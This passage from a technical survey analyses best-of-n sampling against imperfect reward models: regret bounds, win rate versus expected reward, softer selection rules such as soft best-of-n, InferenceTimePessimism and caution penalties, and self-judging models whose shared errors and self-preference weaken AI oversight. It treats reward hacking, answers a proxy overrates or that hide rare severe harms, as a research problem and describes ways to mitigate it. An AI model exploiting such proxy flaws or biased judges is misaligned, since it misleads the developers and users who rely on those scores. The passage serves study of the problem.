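$$C = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^*}\left[\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right].$$

A larger coefficient means worse coverage. If 1% of the base policy's answers are correct and $\pi^*$ is the base policy restricted to those, $C$ is 100.

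Regret is the amount by which best-of-n's expected true reward falls short of the target's. With both rewards between 0 and $R_{\max}$, and with $N$ at least a constant multiple of $C\log(R_{\max}/\varepsilon)$, Huang and colleagues prove that

$$\text{regret} \;\lesssim\; R_{\max}\,\frac{C\,\log(R_{\max}/\varepsilon)}{N} + \sqrt{N\varepsilon^2},$$

where the symbol $\lesssim$ leaves out a constant factor. The first term shrinks as $N$ grows because a larger batch is more likely to contain an answer as good as the target's. The second grows because a larger batch is also more likely to contain an answer that the proxy badly overrates.

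The second term follows from the likelihood-ratio cap. Let $w$ be the factor by which best-of-n changes an answer's probability, and $e$ the proxy's error on that answer. Then

$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}_{\text{best-of-}N}\,|e| &= \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[w\,|e|\big] \\
&\le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[w^2]}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^2]} \\
&\le \sqrt{N}\,\varepsilon.
\end{aligned}
$$

The last step works because $w$ averages 1 under the base policy and never exceeds $N$, so the average of $w^2$ is at most $N$.

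Huang and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound. For every $N$ there is a case with good coverage in which regret is at least of order $\sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}$, up to logarithmic factors. This case concentrates the error in answers that are unlikely to appear in a single draw but likely to appear among $N$. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$ on a scale from 0 to 1, for example, the proxy could overrate 1% of answers by 0.5 and score the rest exactly. If those answers get the highest proxy scores, best-of-100 returns one of them 63% of the time. The worst case differs for each $N$, so the lower bound doesn't imply that any single reward model's regret keeps growing like $\sqrt{N}$.

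Leaving out $R_{\max}$ and logarithms, the best compromise between the two terms is an $N$ proportional to $(C/\varepsilon)^{2/3}$, which gives regret of order $(C\varepsilon^2)^{1/3}$. No method that only samples answers and scores them can guarantee a regret below about $\tfrac{1}{4}\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$, however many samples it draws. Making $\varepsilon$ eight times smaller improves the guarantee for well-tuned best-of-n by a factor of four, but improves the theoretical limit by a factor of eight. Tuning $N$ cannot always close this gap, because a second lower bound shows that in some cases best-of-n cannot beat order $\varepsilon^{2/3}$ at any $N$. Huang and colleagues also designed a softer selection rule that reaches the limit.

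Best-of-n does better under a stricter coverage condition. The uniform coverage coefficient $C_\infty$ is the largest value of $\pi^*(y)/\pi_0(y)$ over all answers, rather than the average. The first term of the bound then becomes $R_{\max}\,e^{-N/C_\infty}$, which shrinks much faster as $N$ grows. In the example where 1% of answers are correct, $C_\infty$ is also 100, and the chance that 300 samples include no correct answer is only 5%. Well-tuned best-of-n then has regret of order $\sqrt{C_\infty\varepsilon^2}$, up to a logarithm, which is the best possible dependence on $\varepsilon$.

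$C_\infty$ can be much larger than $C$. Suppose the target behaves like the base policy except that 1% of the time it gives an excellent answer that the base policy writes once in a million tries. Then $C$ is about 101 and $C_\infty$ is 10,000. Huang and colleagues expect a large gap in most applications, so the better guarantee may rarely be useful outside tasks with clear right and wrong answers.

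### Why win rate gives a different verdict

Sriraman and Block reach a more favourable conclusion about best-of-n by measuring both error and success differently. They object that squared error depends on the scale of the scores, but best-of-n ignores that scale. They add that people usually train and evaluate reward models with comparisons between answers, so nobody observes a numerical true reward. They instead measure error as $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}}$, the probability that the proxy and the true reward disagree about which of two base-policy answers is better. A tie under only one of the two rewards counts as half a disagreement. They measure success as the win rate against the base policy, judged by the true reward instead of the proxy.

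For coverage they use the target policy's $\mathcal{E}_M$-divergence from the base policy, its excess probability above a cap of $M$. With these measures, best-of-n satisfies

$$\text{win-rate regret} \;\lesssim\; N\,\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}}\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}}} + \mathcal{E}_M(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_0), \qquad M = \frac{N}{\log(1/\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}})}.$$

They also prove that no method that only samples and scores can guarantee a regret below the order of $M\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}} + \mathcal{E}_M(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_0)$ at the best choice of $M$. Best-of-n with a well-chosen $N$ comes within a logarithmic factor of this limit, but too large an $N$ can still hurt because the first term grows with $N$. For a comparison with another model's answers instead of the base policy's, the first term is also multiplied by the largest ratio, over all answers, of that model's probability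 to the base policy's.

For typical reward models, the bound is too loose to help choose $N$. A model that gets a quarter of comparisons wrong, which is plausible when even human labellers often disagree, has $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}} = 0.25$. If the omitted constant is 1, the first term exceeds 1 from $N = 3$ onwards, which makes the bound uninformative because regret can never exceed 1. The theorem explains why best-of-n is hard to beat when $N$ is well chosen, but developers still have to find that $N$ by measurement.

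The two papers' results are consistent, because an extreme answer can change an average by any amount but can lose only one comparison. Sriraman and Block explain that the lower bounds on expected reward rely on rare answers where the proxy and the true reward differ, and that such answers barely affect the win rate. In the example with the excellent one-in-a-million answer, a policy that never finds that answer loses at most one percentage point of win rate, even if the answer is worth more than all the others combined. They also prove that a small $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}}$ gives no guarantee about expected reward. When every answer is either right or wrong, the two measures of regret agree up to a constant factor, and well-tuned best-of-n is close to optimal according to both papers' results.

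Win rate is the wrong measure for rare, severe harms. Suppose the earlier one-in-a-million disaster lowers true quality by a million points, while ordinary answers differ by a few. If the reward model ranks the disaster first, best-of-100 raises its probability to about one in 10,000. The win rate falls by at most 0.01 percentage points, but the expected loss from disasters rises from 1 point per answer to 100, far more than selection can gain on ordinary answers.

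Expected true reward includes this loss if its scale covers the full harm of the disaster. But Huang and colleagues' error term is then very loose. Squaring the rare error makes $\varepsilon$ 1,000 points, so $\sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}$ is 10,000 points at $N = 100$. Taylor's bound gives 100 points, which is almost exactly right.

A developer relying on head-to-head comparisons would probably miss the problem. In 10,000 comparisons with the base policy, best-of-100 would lose about 100 even with a perfect reward model, and the disaster would add about one more loss.

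## Softer selection rules

Best-of-n always returns the answer with the highest proxy reward, so one badly overrated answer in the batch can spoil the result. Lowering n makes both overrated and excellent answers rarer. Researchers have proposed rules that keep a large n but change how the program picks the winner. Some spread the choice over several high-scoring candidates. Others lower the scores of unusual answers, because reward models are least reliable on them.

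Each of these rules returns one of the answers it drew, so its likelihood-ratio cap cannot exceed the average number of draws. A softer rule is safer than best-of-n in the worst case only if its cap is below that number.

### Five candidates

Suppose a program has drawn five answers, A to E, with proxy rewards of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. Best-of-5 returns A. Soft best-of-n returns each answer with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda r}$, where $r$ is the proxy reward and a larger $\lambda$ favours high scores more strongly. Sriraman and Block's top-fraction rule with a cap of 2.5 keeps the two highest-scoring answers and picks between them at random.

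| | Best-of-5 | Soft, $\lambda = 5$ | Top two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of A (0.9) | 100% | 51% | 50% |
| Chance of B (0.8) | 0% | 31% | 50% |
| Chance of C, D or E | 0% | 17% | 0% |
| Average true reward if every score is right | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Average true reward if A is really worth 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.55 |

The softer rules lose a little when A's score is right and gain more when it is wrong. With these numbers, picking between the top two beats best-of-5 if A is this badly overrated more than one time in six. Soft best-of-n beats it only if the error rate is above about one in three, because soft best-of-n sometimes returns answers that everyone agrees are poor.

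### Soft best-of-n

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* introduced the rule in this form:

1. Draw $n$ independent answers from the base policy.
2. Compute the proxy reward $r_i$ of each.
3. Return answer $i$ with probability $e^{\lambda r_i} / \sum_j e^{\lambda r_j}$.

The paper's own parameter is a temperature, equal to $1/\lambda$. At a very high temperature, the program picks one of the $n$ draws at random, which is the same as sampling once from the base policy. As the temperature approaches zero, the rule becomes best-of-n. With the five candidates above, raising $\lambda$ from 5 to 20 increases A's chance of being picked from 51% to 88%.

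If $\lambda$ stays fixed while $n$ grows, the rule approaches the exponentially tilted policy, which gives the most proxy reward for its KL divergence. Nobody can sample from that policy directly, because its normalizing constant is a sum over every possible answer. For proxy rewards between 0 and 1, the paper proves that

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\lambda \,\|\, \pi_{\text{soft}}) \le \frac{1}{n}\sinh^2\!\left(\frac{\lambda}{2}\right).$$

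With $\lambda = 3$ and 100 samples, the bound is 0.045 nats. With $\lambda = 10$, lowering the bound to 0.1 nats takes about 55,000 samples.

The paper also argues, mistakenly, that no rate better than $1/n$ is possible. With two equally likely answers that score 0 and 1, and $\lambda = 1$, the tilted policy returns the better answer 73.1% of the time. Soft best-of-n returns it 61.6% of the time with two samples and 67.8% with four, so doubling $n$ roughly halves the error. For small errors, the KL divergence is roughly proportional to the square of the error, so it falls roughly as $1/n^2$.

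Closeness to the tilted policy isn't always desirable. In the paper's main example, three answers have base probabilities of 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05 and rewards of 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. Best-of-10 has a KL divergence of 1.23 nats and an average reward of 0.42. The tilted policy with the same divergence reaches 0.53 by returning the rare top answer 62% of the time, compared with 40% for best-of-10. Soft best-of-n can approach this policy with enough samples, but that makes it a worse choice than best-of-10 if the reward model has overrated the top answer.

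The cap follows from step 3. With scores between 0 and 1, every other draw has at least $e^{-\lambda}$ times the weight of the answer in question. An answer that appears among the draws therefore wins with probability at most $1/(1 + (n-1)e^{-\lambda})$, and each of the $n$ draws is a chance for it to appear, so

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{soft}}(y)}{\pi_0(y)} \le \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\,e^{-\lambda}}.$$

This inequality is a step in a proof by Aminian and colleagues, who use its logarithm as an upper bound on the KL divergence. With $\lambda = 3$, the cap is 16.9 at $n = 100$ and 20.0 at $n = 10{,}000$, and it never exceeds $e^3$, about 20.1. Soft best-of-n can therefore use more samples without a matching rise in worst-case risk. But raw reward-model scores usually have no fixed range, so one extremely high score can take almost all the weight, and the only remaining cap is $n$.

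Aminian and colleagues avoid this problem by converting scores to percentiles. This makes the cap much lower than $e^\lambda$, because high percentiles are rare by definition. As $n$ grows, the cap approaches $\lambda/(1 - e^{-\lambda})$, which is almost exactly $\lambda$ for large $\lambda$.

Using percentiles also makes the soft rule nearly redundant with ordinary best-of-n. With very many samples and $\lambda = 101$, soft best-of-n returns percentile $u$ with a density of about $101\,e^{-101(1-u)}$. The density for ordinary best-of-100 is $100\,u^{99}$, which has almost the same shape. The probability of any class of answers differs by at most about half a percentage point between the two rules, so any errors in the reward model affect both almost equally. Drawing 10,000 answers and softening the choice therefore takes 100 times as many samples as best-of-100 and gives nearly the same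 result.

Converting raw scores to percentiles discards the size of the gaps between them. Soft best-of-n on raw scores uses those gaps, so it is more likely to pick the top answer when that answer scores far above the rest. This helps if a large gap usually reflects quality, and hurts if it usually reflects a scoring error.

Aminian and colleagues also bound the regret of soft best-of-n against the best possible policy. Their measure of proxy error is

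$$\varepsilon_\lambda = \frac{1}{\lambda}\log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\!\left[e^{\lambda(\text{true reward} - \text{proxy reward})^2}\right].$$

For small $\lambda$ this is the average squared error, and for large $\lambda$ it approaches the largest squared error on any answer. The bound for best-of-n therefore depends on the largest error, while the bound for soft best-of-n depends on something closer to an average. But softening also adds a term of order $1/\lambda$ to the bound, so best-of-n has the better bound if the proxy is perfect.

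The bounds are very loose. In an example with a 5% error rate and 256 samples, the best $\lambda$ is 1.9. The formulas then give a regret bound of about 5.2 for soft best-of-n and 9.3 for best-of-n, although regret here cannot exceed 1. The comparison suggests why softening might help but does not show that it does.

Aminian and colleagues tested the rule on prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. A 1-billion-parameter OLMo model wrote up to 256 answers per prompt, and GPT-4o graded the selected ones for harmlessness. With a weak reward model, Beaver, grades under best-of-n fell at large $n$, and they fell less with soft selection. The effect was small, since almost all the average grades lay between 0.48 and 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1. With another weak reward model, Tulu, they tried values of $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 1. Even $\lambda = 1$ makes the top answer only about 1.6 times as likely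 as under the base policy, which is close to no selection. In the robot experiments with a faulty simulator, soft selection also brought only modest gains.

### Best-of-Poisson and HedgeTune

Soft best-of-n has two parameters, $n$ and $\lambda$. Khalaf and colleagues proposed Best-of-Poisson as a rule with only one:

1. Draw a random whole number from a Poisson distribution with mean $\mu$, and add 1 to get $n$.
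2. Run ordinary best-of-n with that $n$.

Averaging the best-of-n density $n\,u^{n-1}$ over the Poisson distribution gives

$$p(u) = (\mu u + 1)\,e^{\mu(u-1)}.$$

The density is highest at $u = 1$, where it equals $\mu + 1$. This cap is also the average number of samples, so the rule is no safer in the worst case than best-of-n with that many samples.

Khalaf and colleagues show that when scores are percentiles, the rule's KL divergence is at most 0.007 nats higher than the tilted policy's at the same average proxy reward. But best-of-n is already close to the tilted policy, with a gap that peaks at about 0.023 nats at $n = 3$ and then shrinks quickly. With $\mu = 99$, the rule's mean percentile and its chance of returning an answer from the top 1% are almost the same as those of best-of-100. The rule's practical advantage is that $\mu$ need not be a whole number, so a developer who trusts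 the reward model only slightly can set $\mu = 0.5$, which falls between no selection and best-of-2.

The same paper offers HedgeTune, a procedure for choosing $n$, $\lambda$ or $\mu$:

1. Collect answers that have both a proxy reward and a true reward.
2. Convert the proxy rewards to percentiles.
3. Write the slope of the average true reward as a function of the parameter.
4. Use a numerical solver to find the parameter value at which the slope is zero.

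For best-of-n, with $r(u)$ as the average true reward at percentile $u$, the condition is

$$\int_0^1 r(u)\,(1 + n\log u)\,u^{n-1}\,du = 0.$$

For soft best-of-n, the right $\lambda$ is the one at which proxy and true reward are, on average, uncorrelated within a batch, with each answer weighted by its probability of selection. Favouring high scores more strongly than this does not improve the answers.

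A zero slope can also mark the bottom of a curve. Khalaf and colleagues rely on their theorem that the true reward has at most one turning point, but the theorem doesn't hold in general. In the earlier counterexample, a solver that starts at $n = 50$ could stop at the minimum near $n = 54$. Plotting the whole curve is safer and requires only the data that HedgeTune already needs.

Khalaf and colleagues first tried their methods on 60,000 answers to a single prompt. When proxy and true reward disagreed only on the top 5% of answers, soft best-of-n with the best $\lambda$ had about 10% more true reward than best-of-n from around $n = 50$. For a more realistic test, they trained proxies with 44 million parameters on between 10,000 and 80,000 comparisons labelled by a gold reward model, in some runs with 25% label noise. They then scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. Where the true reward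 rose and then fell as $n$ grew, best-of-n with a well-chosen $n$ and soft best-of-n with a well-chosen $\lambda$ both reached the peak, and soft best-of-n stayed there at larger $n$. For some proxies that always disagreed with the gold model, the best setting was $\lambda = 0$, at which the proxy has no effect on which answer is selected.

### InferenceTimePessimism

In reinforcement learning, pessimism means assuming the worse value when an estimate is uncertain. Huang and colleagues apply this principle to selection with a penalty on the chi-squared divergence. They look for the policy that maximizes

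$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(y)] - \frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\!\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} - 1\right)^2\right].$$

As the earlier regret bound showed, a small average squared likelihood ratio limits the error that selection can bring in, and the penalty keeps that ratio small. The solution is

$$\pi(y) = \pi_0(y)\,\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{r(y) - \tau}{\beta}\right),$$

where the cut-off $\tau$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Answers below the cut-off get no probability, as with a quantilizer. Above it, the likelihood ratio rises in a straight line instead of jumping to its maximum.

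The algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, samples from this policy approximately:

1. Draw $N$ answers and compute their proxy rewards.
2. Find the $\tau$ for which the average of $\max(0, (r_i - \tau)/\beta)$ over the batch is 1.
3. Draw another $N$ answers and go through them in order. Accept an answer that scores above $\tau$ with probability $(r - \tau)/(R_{\max} - \tau)$, where $R_{\max}$ is the highest possible score.
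4. Return the first accepted answer, or one more draw from the base policy if none is accepted.

In their experiments, Huang and colleagues used the same batch for steps 1 and 3 to save computation.

With $\beta = 0.1$, the cut-off for the five candidates is 0.6. The likelihood ratios are 3 for A, 2 for B and 0 for the others, so A has a 60% chance of being chosen and B has a 40% chance. The average true reward is 0.86 if the scores are right and 0.50 if A's true reward is 0.3.

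No answer can become more than $(R_{\max} - \tau)/\beta$ times as likely, which is at most $1 + R_{\max}/\beta$. This cap is only approximate in practice because the program estimates $\tau$ from a batch. If scores are percentiles from 0 to 1, the cap is $\sqrt{2/\beta}$, so $\beta = 0.0002$ gives a cap of 100. The rule then never returns an answer below the 98th percentile, and it returns one from the top 1% three quarters of the time. Its mean score is 0.993, which is between those of best-of-100 and the exact quantilizer with the same cap.

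This rule reaches the theoretical limit on regret from the previous section. For a fixed $\beta$, Huang and colleagues prove a floor on the true reward that holds for every sufficiently large $N$, though performance can still decline if it starts above the floor. The ideal $\beta$ is about $\varepsilon/\sqrt{C}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the proxy's error and $C$ is the coverage coefficient, but developers rarely know either. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $C = 100$, $\beta$ would be 0.005, which allows a cap of up to about 200.

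Huang and colleagues tested the method on GSM8K, competition mathematics (MATH), and college mathematics and chemistry questions (MMLU). They compared it, at the best $\beta$, with plain best-of-8,192. The table gives the percentage change in GSM8K accuracy relative to the base policy, for the smallest reward model, OASST, and the largest, ArmoRM:

| Base policy | OASST, best-of-8,192 | OASST, pessimism | ArmoRM, best-of-8,192 | ArmoRM, pessimism |
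|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | −5.6 | +0.9 | +13.1 | +12.4 |
| Phi-3-Small | −3.1 | +0.3 | +5.9 | +4.8 |
| Mistral-7B | −12.1 | +4.2 | +63.7 | +53.2 |
| Llama-3-3B | −4.4 | +5.2 | +30.5 | +29.7 |

The pattern holds across all 44 combinations of task, base policy and reward model. With the two smaller reward models, pessimism beat plain best-of-n in 20 of 22 cases and tied in one. With the two larger ones, plain best-of-n did better in 14 of 22. Many of the differences are within the margin of error, but the ten-point loss for Mistral-7B with ArmoRM is not.

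This comparison favours pessimism because Huang and colleagues chose the best $\beta$ but left $n$ at 8,192. They report that best-of-n performs about as well as their method when $n$ is well tuned. They attribute this to the tasks, since their theory predicts that best-of-n is close to optimal when every answer is either right or wrong. They expect their method to have a larger advantage where quality comes in degrees, but their one experiment of that kind, on 128 general instructions, was too small to show whether the methods differ.

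Pessimism can also be unnecessary. For one GSM8K question that Huang and colleagues examined closely, ArmoRM gave its highest scores only to correct answers. Best-of-n with a large $n$ then always succeeds, and softening the selection rule adds a chance of failure.

Aminian and colleagues ran InferenceTimePessimism on their harmlessness test and found it comparable to soft best-of-n. They prefer soft best-of-n because it is easier to implement and tune.

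### Penalties for unusual answers

The rules so far use only the proxy reward. A program can also use the answers themselves, on the theory that a high-scoring answer unlike the others is more likely to be a mistake. Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues (2025), in *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment*, add a bonus for being typical:

1. Draw $N$ answers and compute their proxy rewards.
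2. Turn each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compute the similarity of every pair.
3. Return the answer with the highest value of

$$r(y) + \frac{\beta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{similarity}(y, y_i).$$

Suppose that in the five-candidate example, A's average similarity to the batch is 0.30, B's is 0.70 and C's is 0.75. The rule returns A when $\beta$ is below 0.25 and B when $\beta$ is between 0.25 and 4. When $\beta$ is above 4, it returns C, the most typical of the three, and the proxy reward has little effect on the choice.

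Jinnai and colleagues also tried a KL penalty, which in most cases did no better than plain best-of-n. The penalty depends on the probability of the exact wording, so it treats "Yes I will do it" and "Yes I'll do it" as unrelated answers even though their embeddings are nearly identical.

They tested the rule on general instructions and on requests that probe helpfulness and harmlessness, sampling up to 128 answers per prompt. They used Eurus, one of the most accurate open reward models, as the gold standard. The three proxies correlated weakly with Eurus, with rank correlations of 0.32 to 0.40. The regularized rule had a higher gold reward than best-of-n in most settings.

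Jinnai and colleagues chose $\beta$ separately for each proxy and dataset by checking gold rewards on 1,000 other prompts. The selected values ranged from 0.05 to 20, partly because reward models use different scales, so a value that works for one model may not work for another. A later analysis showed that about ten prompts would have been enough to find a $\beta$ that beats best-of-n.

Jinnai et al. and Yu et al. both note that the number of pairs grows with the square of $N$. With the cosine similarity used in these tests, though, a program doesn't need to compare every pair. An answer's average cosine similarity to the batch equals the inner product of its embedding, scaled to length 1, with the average of all the scaled embeddings. The program can compute that average once, so the computation grows only in proportion to $N$.

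The "caution" method, which Yu and colleagues published in April 2026, measures unusualness inside the reward model. It adapts a technique from reinforcement learning that rewards an agent for visiting unfamiliar situations, and turns the reward into a penalty:

1. Sample ordinary answers from the base policy on a set of training prompts.
2. Train a small network to predict the reward model's internal activations on those answers.
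3. For each new candidate, measure the network's squared prediction error. A large error suggests an answer unlike those in training.
4. Subtract a multiple of that error from the proxy reward, and return the answer with the highest result.

Training the network requires no labels. In their main tests, Yu and colleagues trained it only on GSM8K prompts and then used it on all three benchmarks. The table gives the highest accuracy at any $n$, followed by the accuracy at $n = 512$:

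| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Proxy reward minus penalty | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

On GSM8K, caution beat best-of-n at its best $n$ by 3.3 percentage points. Few other softer rules have beaten best-of-n at its best $n$. Caution's accuracy still fell slightly at large $n$, although Yu and colleagues describe the improvement as monotonic. On the two harder benchmarks, the best policy was to ignore the OASST reward model and return the most ordinary answer. That result is stronger evidence of OASST's poor performance on those tasks than of how it should be used.

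Some of the gain may come from formatting. In one example, OASST scored a long, wrong answer highest of 1,000, even though it lacked the required final line. The penalty moved that answer to 996th and moved a short, correct and properly formatted one from 976th to first. Yu and colleagues think the wrong answer probably looked unusual because of its missing format. An automatic grader needs to find the final answer, so a rule that prefers the usual format would raise accuracy even without improving the reasoning.

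The details of the network matter more than how accurately it predicts the activations. When Yu and colleagues used a larger network that predicted them better, final accuracy on GSM8K was lower because the network also predicted them well for unusual answers. When the target was a random network instead of the reward model, final accuracy never exceeded 74.9%.

### Reward-model ensembles

Training several reward models and comparing their scores can also help detect unreliable scores. The program might rank answers by their average score, their lowest score, or their average score minus a penalty for disagreement. An answer that exploits a quirk of one model then wins only if the other models also give it high scores.

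The benefit of averaging models depends on how correlated their errors are. Suppose each model's error follows a bell curve with the same variance as the true reward. With one model, best-of-100 raises the true reward by 1.77 standard deviations. Averaging five models with independent errors increases the gain to 2.29. If half of each model's error variance is common to all of them, five models give 1.98, and adding more cannot raise the gain above 2.05.

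Real reward models do share errors, since developers often train them on the same comparisons. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) showed that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it. Yu and colleagues also consider ensembles impractical, because a good reward model costs about as much to train as a base language model and most organizations train only one. Developers who already have several reward models can combine an ensemble with any of the other rules here, as Jinnai and colleagues note for their own rule.

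### Choosing the parameters

The table compares the rules as a developer would meet them, with $n$ as the number of answers drawn:

| Rule | Main parameter | Likelihood-ratio cap | Effect of a larger $n$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | $n$ | $n$ | Stronger selection, so true reward can fall |
| Top-fraction rule | Cap $M$ | $M$ | Approaches the exact quantilizer |
| Soft best-of-n | $\lambda$ | Below $n$ and $e^\lambda$, for scores from 0 to 1 | Approaches the tilted policy |
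| Best-of-Poisson | $\mu$ | $\mu + 1$ | Same as best-of-n, since $\mu$ sets the average $n$ |
| InferenceTimePessimism | $\beta$ | About $1 + R_{\max}/\beta$ at most | True reward has a guaranteed floor |
| Regularized best-of-n | Weight on similarity | $n$ | No guarantee; tested up to 128 |
| Caution | Weight on prediction error | $n$ | No guarantee; accuracy fell 1.5 to 7.5 points from its peak in tests up to 512 |
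| Ensemble | Number of models and how to combine them | $n$ | True reward can fall if models make the same errors |

Tuning any of these parameters for the best average quality requires some true rewards or a trusted substitute, such as scores from a stronger judge. Caution needed only rough tuning on GSM8K, where accuracy at $n = 512$ was between 79.8% and 81.0% for every weight from 0.6 to 1, but only 72.5% at a weight of 0.2.

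A developer can choose a parameter for worst-case safety without knowing any true rewards. If a fifty-fold increase in hidden harm is tolerable, the developer can set $M = 50$ in the top-fraction rule. With percentile scores and many samples, $\lambda = 50$ in soft best-of-n or $\beta = 0.0008$ in InferenceTimePessimism gives about the same cap. Regularized best-of-n, caution and ensembles have no parameter that sets such a cap. They may catch the errors their designers had in mind, but in the worst case the most harmful answer in the batch also looks typical and gets a high score from every model.

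A developer who has true rewards for tuning a softer rule can also use them to choose $n$ for plain best-of-n, so the fairer comparison is with best-of-n tuned this way. Rules that only reweight the proxy scores have shown little advantage over tuned best-of-n in the published tests. They are most useful when $n$ is already large for some other reason, or when the developer can't predict which $n$ gives the highest true reward. Caution beat the best plain best-of-n result because its prediction error contains information that the scores lack. Regularized best-of-n also uses extra information, and its advantage appeared mainly with weak proxies.

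## Models that judge their own samples

Building a reward model requires human comparisons and a separate training run, and many systems do without one. In self-judged best-of-n, the model that writes the n answers also scores them to choose one. *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026) describes a competitive-programming system in which a model writes many programs in parallel and judges each one several times. The system then ranks the programs by their number of favourable verdicts.

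There are four common ways to get a ranking out of the model that wrote the answers:

1. Pointwise scoring. The model reads one answer at a time and gives it a grade, or a verdict of right or wrong.
2. Pairwise comparison. The model reads two answers together and picks the better one, and a tournament turns the results into a ranking.
3. Confidence. A formula computes a score from the token probabilities that the model produced while writing, so nothing has to read the answer again.
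4. Majority voting, also called self-consistency. A program extracts the final answer from each sample and returns the most common one.

All four scores come from the same training as the answers, so a mistake in an answer and a mistake in its score often have the same cause. This limits how much selection can help.

### The generation–verification gap

Self-judging helps only if a model is better at recognizing good answers than at writing them. Researchers call this difference the generation–verification gap. *Mind the Gap* (2024) defines it for any generator and verifier, and treats self-improvement as the case where one model does both. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) gives a best-of-n version, which is positive when the verifier's choice from n samples is correct more often than a single sample.

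Some answers, such as a completed Sudoku, are much easier to check than to produce. For others, such as who won a battle, checking takes the same knowledge as answering. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models on nine benchmarks and found larger gains from verification in mathematics and logic than in factual recall.

They measured what happens when a program keeps sampling until the judge accepts an answer. If a fraction $a$ of the samples are correct, and the judge accepts correct answers at rate $t$ and wrong ones at rate $f$, then

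$$\text{verifier gain} = \frac{a\,t}{a\,t + (1-a)\,f} - a.$$

Suppose half the samples are correct and the judge accepts 90% of them. If it also accepts 30% of the wrong ones, 75% of the accepted samples are correct. If it accepts 70% of the wrong ones, only 56% of the accepted samples are correct.

Models gained least when they checked their own answers and most when a model from a different family checked them. More accurate models did not gain more from checking themselves, and were more likely to accept a wrong answer if they or a model from the same family had written it. Among pairs from different families, the gain was smaller when the two models' solutions were more similar.

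Training models to reason made self-checking less useful and cross-family checking more useful. Lu and colleagues suggest that reasoning models already check their work as they write. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. If so, the model has already missed the mistakes that remain, and it rarely finds them on a second check.

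### Shared mistakes and self-preference

Suppose a model has wrongly learned that Python's `range(1, 10)` includes 10. Many of its programs will stop one step too early, and the same model will judge them correct even if asked five more times. But it can usually spot a random slip, such as a miscopied number in one sample, on a second reading because it wouldn't normally make that mistake.

Much of the research on this problem concerns self-preference, which Panickssery, Bowman and Feng defined in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) as a model's tendency to favour its own outputs over texts by other models and people. Some of that preference is justified, since a strong model's answers are often better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) separated justified from harmful self-preference and found that much of the self-preference of capable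 models was justified. But when stronger models answered wrongly, they showed a greater bias towards their own answers than weaker models did. Having the judge reason at length before its verdict reduced harmful self-preference.

Estimates of the remaining bias depend heavily on the task. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) corrected for judges being unreliable on questions they find hard. This removed almost 99% of the measured self-preference on MATH500, but on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, seven of 11 models still showed a significant bias. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge ranked its own answers to medical questions higher than outside judges ranked them. Hiding the models' names made little difference, and judges favoured answers from their own model family about as much as their own answers.

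When a model picks the best of its own samples, a general preference for its own writing does no harm because it raises every candidate's score equally. Bias causes harm when it varies between candidates, such as when the model gives higher scores to answers that contain its usual misconception. Studies of self-preference are therefore only indirect evidence about best-of-n, and the bias they measure matters most when the candidates come from several models.

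Using a different model as the judge helps only if that model makes different mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied multiple-choice questions that two models had both answered wrongly. Among the 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they chose randomly among the three wrong options. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies.

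Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, connected this overlap to judging. Their measure of similarity is

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}},$$

where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often two models agree and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often they would agree if they were equally accurate but independent. Nine judges marked the answers of 39 models without seeing the correct ones, and every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself. The link remained after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. In one case, a Qwen judge with 72 billion parameters rated its 7-billion-parameter sibling 71% correct and a larger Llama model 67% correct. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, the sibling had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

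Goel and colleagues also found, across 130 models, that more capable models made mistakes more similar to each other's. If that trend has continued, finding an independent judge for a frontier model is harder than the tests on older open models suggest.

### Averaging judges in the Gaussian model

The earlier example with bell-curve errors extends to several judges. The true reward again has variance 1, and one judge's error has variance $\sigma^2$. If an answer scores $z$ standard deviations above the mean, its expected true reward is $\rho z$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between score and truth. Best-of-n picks the highest score, so

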